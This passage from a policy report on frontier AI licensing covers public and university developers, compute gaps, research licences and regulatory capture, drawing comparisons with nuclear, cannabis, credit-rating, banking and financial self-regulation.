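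Followers can also train their models on the answers of the leaders' models, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Distillation makes following cheaper but probably makes overtaking less likely, since a company that depends on another's answers needs the other to stay ahead. Most AI companies forbid distillation in their terms of service, and a licensed entrant would have more to lose than a foreign company if a regulator caught it distilling.

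If a cheaper method let small companies reach the frontier, many of them might not need a licence, because their models, like o1-mini, would fall below the compute threshold. If the regulator then lowered the threshold or tested capabilities instead, these companies would need licences just as entry had become affordable.

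## Whether universities and public developers could hold licences

Universities and governments don't need to make a profit from a model, so they could enter a market that investors avoid. Many countries are now building their own computing capacity, datasets and models, according to *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025). Whether a public body would need a training licence depends on what it wants to do.

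### Training, studying and hosting

A university that trained a model above the trigger threshold would need a training licence like anyone else. But most academics who work on frontier models want to study models that companies have already built. They need access to those models, and for some experiments to the weights, but not permission to train their own. A carelessly drafted law could still cover them. S. 5616 counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer, and the Center for AI Policy draft would require a permit to possess the weights.

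Some public bodies only run shared computers that other people use to train models. Like commercial cloud companies, they would have to prove that their part of the system was secure. ControlAI's threshold for a compute licence is so low that Princeton, which bought 300 H100 chips for its researchers, would need one.

Better access to developers' models would probably help most universities more than a right to train their own. Asawa and Gonzalez complain in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that AI companies decide which outside researchers get access, what they may study and when access ends. A licensing law could change this without licensing universities, by making access a condition of every developer's training licence and letting an independent panel choose the projects. Researchers could work with the weights on the developer's premises, so there would be no extra copy to protect.

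### The gap in computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Anthropic 1.19 million. The table compares public resources with OpenAI's total. Each Nvidia chip in the British and Swiss machines counts as one H100, and each chip in the planned American and EU facilities counts as 2.5.

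| Public resource | Status | Approximate size in H100s | Share of OpenAI's 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot | 2024 estimate | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| Isambard-AI, UK | Running | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| Alps, Switzerland | Running | 10,800 | 0.6% |
| UK research network after expansion | Planned for 2030 | 130,000 | 7% |
| Solstice, US Department of Energy | Announced in 2025 | 250,000 | 14% |
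| Seven EU gigafactories at full size | Tender open | 1.5 million | 86% |

The NAIRR figure comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and is out of date. One supercomputer, Summit, provided seven eighths of the capacity and was due to retire that October. All the computing time then allocated to NAIRR's AI projects came to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and no single project could have had it all. The programme has since supported more than 800 projects, according to NSF, the federal science agency that leads it. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that a new operations centre will receive $35 million over five years, but that money is for coordination, training and a web portal.

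Britain's public computing capacity did not change between July 2025 and April 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament from the minister responsible, lists about 5,448 Nvidia chips at Isambard-AI in Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips at Dawn in Cambridge. The government plans to expand this network twentyfold by 2030. In the United States, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes a planned machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, partly to train frontier models for open science, although industry would share it.

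The EU's gigafactories would come much closer to the frontier, but none exists yet. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts their minimum sizes at 75,000 chips at four sites and 100,000 at three. E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* gives ranges that start at 25,000 and 40,000, which probably describe the first phase. No bids had arrived by late October, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026) reports that the deadlines are now 3 December for one group of sites and 4 February 2027 for the other, partly to give governments time to commit money.

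The winners should start operating within 18 months of their selection, which means late 2028 at the earliest. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If it only doubles each year after that, it will reach about 14 million H100s by the end of 2028. All seven gigafactories at full size would equal 11% of that.

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the EU's AI gigafactories as facilities led by industry, with public bodies buying computing time as an "anchor customer". The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and national governments must at least match them, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Large American cloud companies may also be anchor customers, so a European university would be one of many users of a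 site.

### What Apertus achieved

The best example of a public developer is the Swiss partnership of ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, which released Apertus, a family of models with open weights, data and code, in September 2025. Training the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the project's technical report, *Apertus* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 74 times as much.

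Apertus would not have needed a licence under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but later versions might. Version 1.5, released in October 2026, trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on about two trillion more tokens, which adds roughly 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act counts compute cumulatively and probably includes fine-tuning. If a licensing law did the same, three more upgrades of this size would take Apertus over the threshold, even if it were further behind the frontier by then.

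Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, regard the project as proof that public institutions can build open models at scale, but acknowledge that fully open models still trail those whose developers publish only the weights. Apertus had an unusual advantage because the Swiss had just bought a suitable computer. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that the launch of this computer, Alps, which has 10,752 suitable chips, prompted the decision to build a model.

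### What it would cost to catch up

At $2 an hour for an H100, repeating the Grok 4 training run would cost about $700 million, which a rich country could afford. But the experiments before a run usually cost more than the run, and a public developer would have to keep paying for new models. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. At the same price per chip, matching OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would cost about $87 billion.

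OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026 alone. Britain's entire public computing programme to 2030, worth up to £2 billion, would cover about 20 days of that spending. The gap is also growing, as Epoch AI found that the computing power of public clusters had grown 1.8-fold a year since 2019, compared with 2.7-fold for private ones.

Requiring licence holders to share computing capacity with outside researchers would be much cheaper. If OpenAI had had to reserve 1% of its capacity for them at the end of 2025, the researchers would have had about 17,000 H100s, three times as many as Isambard-AI has.

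### The case for a research commons

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, published in June 2026, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposed something more ambitious, a "research commons" funded by governments, companies and donors. Leading scientists could work there at the frontier without joining a private laboratory, with computing power, engineers and access to the best models provided.

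Konwinski objects partly to the power of a few companies to decide who may do frontier research. He also argues that medicine and aviation became safer because outsiders could find mistakes and challenge the people who made them, and he thinks AI needs the same scrutiny. He accepts that the commons would have less money than the largest companies, but expects scarcity to push its researchers towards methods that those companies overlook.

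His comparison of AI to the internet, which grew from open protocols that nobody owned, is weaker. A frontier model costs billions, and its developer has to guard it because a thief could use it as a weapon. Neither problem arises with a protocol, which costs almost nothing to copy.

The cost would be hard to justify to other scientists. A commons that spent $5 billion a year would have a tenth of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 but would cost the equivalent of more than half of what NSF spends on all of American science. Darío Gil, who leads the government's Genesis Mission for AI in science, has already had to deny reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

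Security is a problem for a commons because its purpose is to share. Asawa and Gonzalez suggest institutions that would pass on knowledge responsibly without always publishing weights or trade secrets. This seems right, though it would make the commons less open than its name suggests. They also want permanent funding, because today's leading laboratories began with similar ideals and changed when they needed investors. No legislature can guarantee permanent funding. An endowment could come close, but with a 5% annual payout it would need $100 billion to provide $5 billion a year.

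A commons might also end up depending on the companies it was meant to balance. NAIRR already relies partly on cloud credits and other resources donated by firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Lawfare. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns of "value capture", in which private companies get most of the benefit of public computing. If a commons rented its chips from Microsoft and its best researchers left for OpenAI, much of the public spending would have benefited incumbents.

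### A joint international laboratory

Countries could share the cost of a single laboratory, which supporters often call a "CERN for AI" after the European centre for particle physics. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2025 that a European version would cost roughly €30–35 billion in its first three years. That is many times CERN's budget, but split among 25 countries it would average less than €500 million a year each.

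*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, makes the more radical proposal that a joint laboratory be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, which amounts to a worldwide cap of one developer. This would end racing between developers if every country complied, but newcomers could enter only by joining the laboratory.

CERN is a poor security model for an international AI laboratory. It publishes its results and welcomes thousands of visiting scientists, whereas an AI laboratory would have to keep its weights secret from most of them. Each member state would also want its own people on the staff, so there would be more insiders to vet. National rules could also disrupt the work. If the laboratory had been in the United States and received a letter like the one sent to Anthropic in June 2026, it would have had to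 deny most of its staff access to its own models.

Members of an international AI laboratory may also fall out. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine, and Russian physicists left with knowledge that was mostly public. A country leaving an AI laboratory might demand a copy of the model weights it had helped pay for. The founding treaty would have to settle whether it could have one, who could order a shutdown, and who would regulate the laboratory. CERN, for example, is outside the ordinary jurisdiction of France and Switzerland, so it made a special agreement on radiation safety with both countries' authorities.

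### Whether the state can license its own competitors

A government with its own AI developer might approve that developer too easily, delay a private rival or pass on secrets from the rival's application. A government that invests in AI companies has the same conflict of interest on a smaller scale. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund backs start-ups and offers them up to a million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. If Britain introduced licences, officials would be judging competitors of companies the government partly owned.

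A government regulator can be strict with a government-owned operator, as American nuclear regulation shows. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the reactors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, and has fined it several times. The NRC is separate from the body that promoted nuclear power. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics accused it of neglecting safety to help the industry. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to the NRC.

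The government did much worse when it supervised itself. Its nuclear weapons plants were largely exempt from outside licensing, and cleaning up the contamination they left is expected to cost more than $500 billion. Public AI developers should therefore need licences on the same terms as companies, issued by an agency that does not run or fund those developers. Outside evaluators should test their models, and the agency should publish its reasons for each decision.

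Even then, the same president or prime minister may control both the regulator and the laboratory. The conflict would be worst in a capped scheme, where granting a licence to the state's laboratory might mean denying one to a private developer. In an open scheme, the regulator could approve both.

### Research reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has a separate class of licence for reactors used in research. Section 104(c) requires the regulator to impose "only such minimum amount of regulation" as safety and security require, so that "widespread and diverse" research can take place. The law exempts non-profit universities from buying the usual accident insurance, and the government covers most of their liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges them no annual fee, and the Department of Energy supplies their fuel.

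Despite this help, the number of university reactors fell from a peak of more than 60 to fewer than 30 by the early 2000s, when Cornell and Michigan closed theirs, mainly because of cost and falling use. About two dozen universities hold operating licences today. There has been a small revival since the closures. In 2024, about two years after applying, Abilene Christian University in Texas received a permit to build a new type of research reactor, the first American research reactor approved for construction in decades. Lighter regulation made it possible for universities to keep their reactors, but many gave them up because they could not or would not pay for them.

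Light regulation was reasonable because these reactors are small. Most produce no more than one or two megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 for a large power station, so an accident would release far less radiation. But a frontier model trained at a university would be as dangerous as the same model trained at Google, so the comparison supports lighter rules for smaller models, but not for universities as such.

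Security on campus has also been uneven. In 2005, ABC News sent graduate students to visit 25 university reactors, where they found unlocked doors, unstaffed guard booths and a guard who seemed to be asleep. The government has reduced the risk at most university reactors by replacing highly enriched fuel, which could be used in a bomb. AI has no equivalent of safer fuel, because a stolen model keeps all its capabilities.

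### The cannabis monopoly

From 1968 to 2021, the University of Mississippi was the only institution allowed to grow cannabis for American research. It did so under a federal contract, which the National Institute on Drug Abuse managed for most of that time. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which registers growers, argued that a 1961 United Nations treaty required tight government control of the crop. It also thought one grower could supply all the researchers who needed cannabis.

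Many researchers disagreed. Daniela Vergara and colleagues, in *Compromised External Validity* (2017), found that the government's cannabis was much weaker and less varied than what dispensaries sold in four American cities, so trials that used it revealed little about the cannabis people consumed. Sue Sisley, a doctor who was testing cannabis on veterans with post-traumatic stress, complained that some of her supply was mouldy. Others objected that an institute devoted to drug abuse controlled the supply for studies of medical benefits.

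Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied to become a second grower in 2001. An administrative judge recommended approval in 2007, but the DEA refused in 2009 and a federal court upheld the refusal in 2013. The DEA announced in 2016 that it would accept more growers, but left dozens of applications undecided, and Sisley's institute sued in 2019. The DEA issued new rules in December 2020 and began to register other growers in 2021, 20 years after Craker applied.

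A single public AI laboratory could create the same problem. If its main purpose were cyber defence, for example, it might never build the model that someone studying political persuasion needed. Licensing several research developers would be better, even if each had less computing power. Applicants for research licences also need deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal as much as companies do, as the DEA's long silence shows.

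### A research licence for AI

A country that requires licences for training above 10^25 FLOP could offer a research licence that allowed universities and public laboratories to train models with up to 10^26 FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used in the Grok 4 run. Few of them would soon reach that ceiling, because such a run would occupy the entire Alps supercomputer for about nine months. The regulator could raise the ceiling as the frontier moved, but only after checking what models of that size could do.

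The licence should also let its holders keep copies of other developers' models, with the owners' agreement, and do experiments that a commercial licence might forbid. Safety researchers sometimes remove a model's safeguards or train it to deceive people, to learn how to detect such behaviour. The regulator could approve a whole programme of these experiments at once, as ethics boards sometimes do in medicine.

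The regulator could charge universities and public developers lower fees, set them easier financial tests and require less routine paperwork. The government could cover their liability, as it does for university reactors, and the regulator could supervise new developers more closely instead of requiring a track record. If the country capped commercial licences, research licences should not count towards the cap, though the regulator would still have to consider the accident risk that each one added.

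Some duties should stay the same as for a company training a model of similar capability:

- protecting the weights
- vetting everyone who can copy them
- reporting incidents
- passing shutdown drills
- testing a model before releasing it

Vetting would be awkward for universities. More than half of the computer science graduate students at American universities come from abroad, and many universities refuse work that they can't publish. For defence research, MIT set up a separate site, Lincoln Laboratory, with its own staff and security. Several universities could share a similar site for training large models and train smaller ones on campus.

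### Stopping companies from using it as a loophole

A company might pay a university to do most of a training run and then finish the model itself. If the university used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the company added 9 × 10^24, the company's own share would be just below the 10^25 threshold. If the regulator counted all the compute used to train the model, the total would be almost 10^26 FLOP and the company would need a commercial licence. The regulator should also add together runs by different universities if the universities have the same sponsor and intend to combine the results.

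Since 2019, nuclear law has let a reactor keep its status as a research reactor if no more than 75% of its annual costs go towards commercial sales and no more than 50% towards selling energy. A similar test would work badly for AI, because a developer can build a very valuable model before it sells anything. OpenAI, for example, began as a non-profit research laboratory in 2015 and launched its first commercial product in 2020.

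The restriction should therefore apply to the model as well as the organisation. Anyone who wanted to sell a model trained under a research licence, or use it inside a business, would first need a commercial licence that covered it. Sponsors should not get exclusive rights to the results, because a company could then use a university as a cheaper research department with lighter supervision.

These rules need not stop professors from starting companies. A team that left a university could apply for an ordinary licence and cite the training runs it had already completed safely. It would have a track record that most start-ups lack, but it would still need to raise money.

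## Whether the first licensees would become permanent incumbents

Critics of licensing often argue that the first developers to get licences would never lose their lead. They reason that regulators base their standards on what the leading developers already do, that those developers have the expertise and money to shape the standards further in their own favour, and that a licence requirement keeps out rivals that would otherwise displace them. If all three premises are true, the first licensees would keep their lead even if the number of licences were not capped.

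### Who makes the argument

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and benefit from it, above all because the state can keep competitors out. A rule that costs each customer a dollar may be worth millions to each of a few firms, so the firms lobby for it and the customers don't notice. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation serves the regulated firms instead of the public. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new national airline since its creation in 1938.

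Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied the idea to AI in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They see the lobbying for licences as an attempt at capture, and think licensed companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology. They also regard concentration as a safety risk in itself, because when thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all.

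In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Howard objects that newcomers would need permission to build anything as good as the leaders' models, and that the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. Tom Wheeler draws on his experience as FCC chair from 2013 to 2017 in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024). He writes that broadcast licences originally came with expectations about competition, fairness and diversity of voices, but the industry got the government to weaken or drop many of these expectations and still kept the licences.

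### How well the premises hold up

There is good evidence that standards copy what incumbents already do. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes that every frontier developer publish a safety framework, and notes that most already have one. It would take other rules from industry best practice and from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association.

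Copying does not always hurt newcomers, because they can adapt a published framework for much less than it cost to write the first one. It does more harm if the standard prescribes the incumbents' methods instead of a result. In Wheeler's example, the FCC limited radio interference from the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo but did not tell the manufacturer how to design it. An AI regulator could likewise require a developer's model weights to withstand a skilled team's attempt to steal them, without specifying how many security staff the developer must employ.

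Incumbents have expertise and money, but they often want different rules. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against a standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had discussed. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill on safety plans for the largest models, which the governor then vetoed. The bill would have covered few developers besides the leaders, so companies that mainly wanted to keep rivals out had some reason to support it. Still, companies that disagree about other rules may all accept one that burdens new competitors more than it burdens them.

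The premise about excluded rivals is the weakest, because frontier AI is already concentrated without licences. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, and most recent entrants have had very rich backers. Howard also expects concentration without licensing, because companies with full access to strong models can use them to build better ones.

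Licensing would exclude few rivals if few would have succeeded anyway, but even a few can matter a great deal in a small market. If there were five developers at the frontier and one newcomer joined them every two years, there would be ten after a decade, assuming that nobody left. A licence requirement that kept out every newcomer would hold the number at five.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing cannot work because training keeps getting cheaper. Their example was Falcon, an open model that they estimated anyone could train for less than $1 million. This argument is in tension with their fear of entrenchment, since licensing cannot protect incumbents from new competitors if the government cannot stop people from training models. The two claims are compatible if the people who evade the law are mostly criminals or foreign developers. Licensing would then fail to stop the most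 dangerous developers while keeping out law-abiding start-ups, which cannot hide because they need customers and investors.

Even a developer that keeps its licence may lose its market, as taxi medallion owners did when Uber arrived.

### Credit rating agencies

The American credit rating industry is probably the closest match to what critics fear. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds with high ratings from a "nationally recognized" agency. It recognised the three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, from the start.

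No law capped the number of recognised agencies, but the SEC published no formal criteria and added only four more in the next 25 years. By the end of 2000, mergers had reduced the total to three again. An applicant had to show that investors already relied on its ratings, but investors had little reason to rely on ratings that regulators did not recognise. Egan-Jones, a small agency, applied in 1998 and was not recognised until 2007. In the meantime, the three recognised agencies rated Enron's debt as safe enough for cautious investors until four days before the company filed for bankruptcy.

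Congress replaced this system in 2006 with registration on published terms. An agency needed three years of experience and letters from ten large investors, and the SEC had 90 days to approve its application or begin proceedings to refuse it. About ten agencies are now registered, but the three largest still account for roughly 94% of outstanding ratings, down from about 98% when registration began. Newer agencies have done much better in asset-backed securities, where the incumbents' mistakes before the 2008 crisis had angered investors.

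The three agencies already led the market in 1975, so licensing did not create their dominance. Investors also like to compare thousands of bonds on a familiar scale, and many investment funds' rules mention the big agencies by name. But official recognition protected the leaders for three decades, and nobody knows how large their rivals would have grown without it. An AI regulator that started with vague criteria and planned to open the scheme later might do so too late for newcomers to catch up. It should also avoid requiring three years of experience, since xAI reached the frontier in less than two.

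In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch gained market share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave more generous ratings that predicted defaults less well. Borrowers choose and pay their rating agency, so agencies compete partly by being lenient. Safety evaluators would have the same incentive if AI developers chose and paid them.

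### New banks

American banks need a government charter, yet more than 2,000 new ones opened between 1990 and 2008. Only seven opened in the next five years. Many bankers blamed the stricter rules that followed the financial crisis.

Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested this explanation in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016). They used data from 1976 to 2013 to estimate how the number of new banks responded to interest rates and demand for banking. They concluded that at least 75% of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation, mainly because very low interest rates made new banks unprofitable.

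Regulation therefore explains at most a quarter of the fall. The number of new banks fell from about 105 a year to between one and two, so a quarter of the fall is about 26 banks a year, which is more than have opened in any single year since.

Later events suggest that the estimate may understate the effect of regulation. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates above 5% in 2023, but fewer than 20 new banks opened that year. Regulators had already reversed one of the stricter rules in 2016, when they cut the special supervision period for new banks from seven years back to three. Other lasting costs, such as technology and compliance staff, may explain why so few opened, or investors may find it easier to buy a small bank than to start one.

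The earlier boom in new banks shows that many firms can enter a market even when they need a licence. However, a new bank can open with perhaps $20 million and stay small for decades, while a frontier developer has to spend billions before it can compete. Banking is therefore a better guide to entry below the frontier than at it.

### China's filing scheme

China already requires permission for many AI services. Its Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 (Zhang 2024, *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*). Anyone offering the public a service that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file it with the authorities. The provider can't launch until the Cyberspace Administration of China accepts the filing, so the filing works as a deployment licence. A company whose app runs on another company's approved model usually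 needs only a simpler local registration.

A 2024 technical standard requires providers to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They must also write at least 2,000 test questions, many on political topics, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must pass. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

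By November 2025, Chinese authorities had accepted more than 600 services and registered about 300 apps. The first group, accepted in August 2023, included Baidu and ByteDance, but also the start-ups Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan and two public research institutes. Baichuan was only a few months old. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in China, so the rules have helped domestic newcomers partly by protecting them from foreign competition.

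Zhang thinks licensing harms competition and is unnecessary for controlling what chatbots say. China's numbers suggest a licensing scheme can admit hundreds of providers, but the authorities do not publish refusals, and nobody can count the services that companies never tried to launch.

These numbers are weak evidence about what would happen under a capped training licence. China sets no limit on the number of services it approves. Its rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so a start-up can train first and apply afterwards. Many of the approved services are small or specialised, and few of their providers compete at the frontier. A developer can also fix a chatbot's political answers far more cheaply than it can protect a model's weights from a foreign state.

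### What developers have proposed for themselves

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a framework for federal regulation in June 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own in July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Google and Hassabis both want a body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and the SEC supervises it.

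| Proposal | Who would be covered | Who would write the tests | Could anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developers of the most capable models | CAISI, working with developers | No |
| Anthropic | Developers above 10^25 FLOP with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | Developers at first, with outside evaluators checking their work | Yes, under several of the options |
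| Google | Developers of frontier models, at first those above 10^26 FLOP | An industry-funded body, with government experts | Possibly, through binding rules on members |
| Hassabis | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores | An industry-funded body, at first in consultation with developers | Yes, once the tests become compulsory |

None of these proposals includes a cap or a training licence, though Hassabis's comes closest to licensing. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, a frontier model would have to pass an assessment before anyone could deploy it in the United States. That would be a deployment licence, issued by a body funded mostly by the leading developers.

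OpenAI's position only partly fits Stigler's theory. In 2023 the company asked for a licensing agency, as the theory would predict of a market leader. By 2026 it wanted an evaluator that could not stop a release. Such an evaluator would do little to keep rivals out or to constrain OpenAI. Regulatory capture can produce weak rules as well as rules that exclude rivals, and an incumbent may prefer either, depending on whether it worries more about competitors or about the government.

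OpenAI promises that its blueprint would reduce risk without "locking today's industry structure into law". The Institute for Security and Technology replies that audits and evaluations would still act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up reaching the frontier, and that the blueprint does not specify the threshold or who pays. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation. If CAISI missed its deadline, a newcomer could release its model but might be unable to sell it to the government, while an incumbent in the same position could keep selling the older models that CAISI had already tested.

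Anthropic (2026) proposes a framework with more protections for entrants. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions in a fast-track court process. A start-up with less than $500 million in AI revenue could spend almost $1 billion a year on research before the rules applied. But unlike the FRONTIER Act, the framework would cover a developer with no revenue if it spent more than that.

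Whoever writes the tests can favour some companies without naming them. Hassabis suggests checking that models produce readable text that shows their reasoning. This is sensible for safety, because people can inspect the text for signs of deception. But a newcomer might compete by using a cheaper method in which the model reasons without words, and the test would exclude an innovation that could displace an incumbent. A regulator should at least let such a developer prove by other means that its model is safe.

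FINRA is also a less reassuring model for an industry of five companies than for one of thousands. It has more than 3,000 member firms and reserves some board seats for small ones. In an AI version with five members, each might provide a fifth of the budget, and all five would benefit from keeping out a sixth. The Cato Institute points out that expulsion from FINRA can amount to exclusion from the securities industry, and that an AI body could have similar power.

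Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough. That might prevent a disaster, but an agreement between competitors to hold back their products is normally illegal. A slowdown could also keep late starters behind, as the SAFE Act's growth limits might.

The government took up the idea in July. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that neither the tests nor the funding was clear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop the plan, according to Lawfare. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body of their own (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that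 the body would operate without government oversight and might open by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

A private body of this kind could not legally stop anyone from training a model, but insurers and large customers might insist on its approval. Congress might also copy its standards into a licensing law, in which case the first licensees would have written their own entry criteria.

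*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* defends the FINRA model against the charge of capture, arguing that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying and that a formal process would give the government and outsiders a defined role. It adds that industry funding would let the body pay market wages. This defence is reasonable for a body that the government supervises, but it doesn't cover one that the companies run alone. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, concludes from the history of finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advises accepting a similar offer that AI companies made to the G7 governments, provided that government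 and civil society take part and the results are enforceable.

### Evidence of capture in AI policy

Researchers have only begun to study capture in AI policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies affect which problems governments work on. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information.

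The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or too much attention to some goals at the expense of others. They worried less about strict rules that kept newcomers out. However, interviews record what experts believe and cannot measure how much companies have changed the law.

In *Bias Baked In* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory examined the European committee that drafts technical standards for the EU's AI Act. More than half of the members it identified worked for companies or consultancies, and only about 9% came from civil society. The group is a longstanding critic of corporate lobbying, and membership doesn't prove influence. But a start-up can rarely spare an engineer for years of committee meetings, so large companies are likely to have more say even if nobody intends to exclude start-ups.

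Developers are divided in their political spending along the same lines as in the dispute over standards. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. So far, much of the industry's money has gone into preventing rules. That could change once a licensing law exists, because companies would then gain more from lobbying to tighten the entry criteria than from lobbying to abolish them.

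### Safeguards against capture

A regulator is easier to influence if the companies it regulates can cut its budget. To prevent this, Congress could set the fee in law or charge someone other than those companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and which Google suggests as a model for AI, gets most of its money from companies that hire auditors, and none of its annual fee from the audit firms. An AI equivalent would be a levy on developers' large business customers. Anthropic suggests paying outside evaluators from a common industry fund and assigning them at random, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the government could test the models itself, since there are so few frontier developers.

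Staffing the regulator is harder, because almost everyone who understands frontier models has worked for a company that builds them. KPMG hired staff from its own regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case. An AI evaluator who took secret test questions to a new employer could do similar damage, since the company could train its next model to pass while a newcomer faced the test unprepared.

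A ban on joining a developer for a year or two after leaving the regulator would reduce this risk but also put off recruits. The prospect of a job in industry does not always make officials lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that, except in Washington, SEC lawyers who later joined firms defending clients against the agency had generally been tougher than their peers, perhaps to show off their skills. It would probably be better to keep bans short, replace test questions whenever someone who has seen them leaves, and forbid staff to own shares in developers.

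In 2014, Britain's main banking regulator gained a legal objective to facilitate effective competition. A year earlier, the country's bank regulators had lowered some capital requirements for new banks and let them obtain a restricted licence while they finished hiring staff and building systems. Britain authorised roughly 30 new banks over about a decade, even though interest rates were close to zero for most of it. The United States, with five times the population, had only a handful of new banks a year for much of that period. The four largest British banks still hold most personal current accounts, so the policy did more to help newcomers enter than to help them overtake the largest banks. An AI regulator with the same duty should put safety ahead of competition, as British bank regulators do.

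American securities law forbids the SEC to adopt rules that burden competition unnecessarily, and it applies a similar test to FINRA's rules. A licensing law could include the same test. It could also require the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission to review the entry criteria every two years, because competition authorities can look for barriers that a safety regulator misses. Antitrust law also limits what incumbents can do through a licensing body. North Carolina's dental board, on which practising dentists held most of the seats, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because the state did not actively supervise it. AI companies may need an antitrust exemption to share information about accidents, but Congress should not extend it to decisions about who may enter the market.

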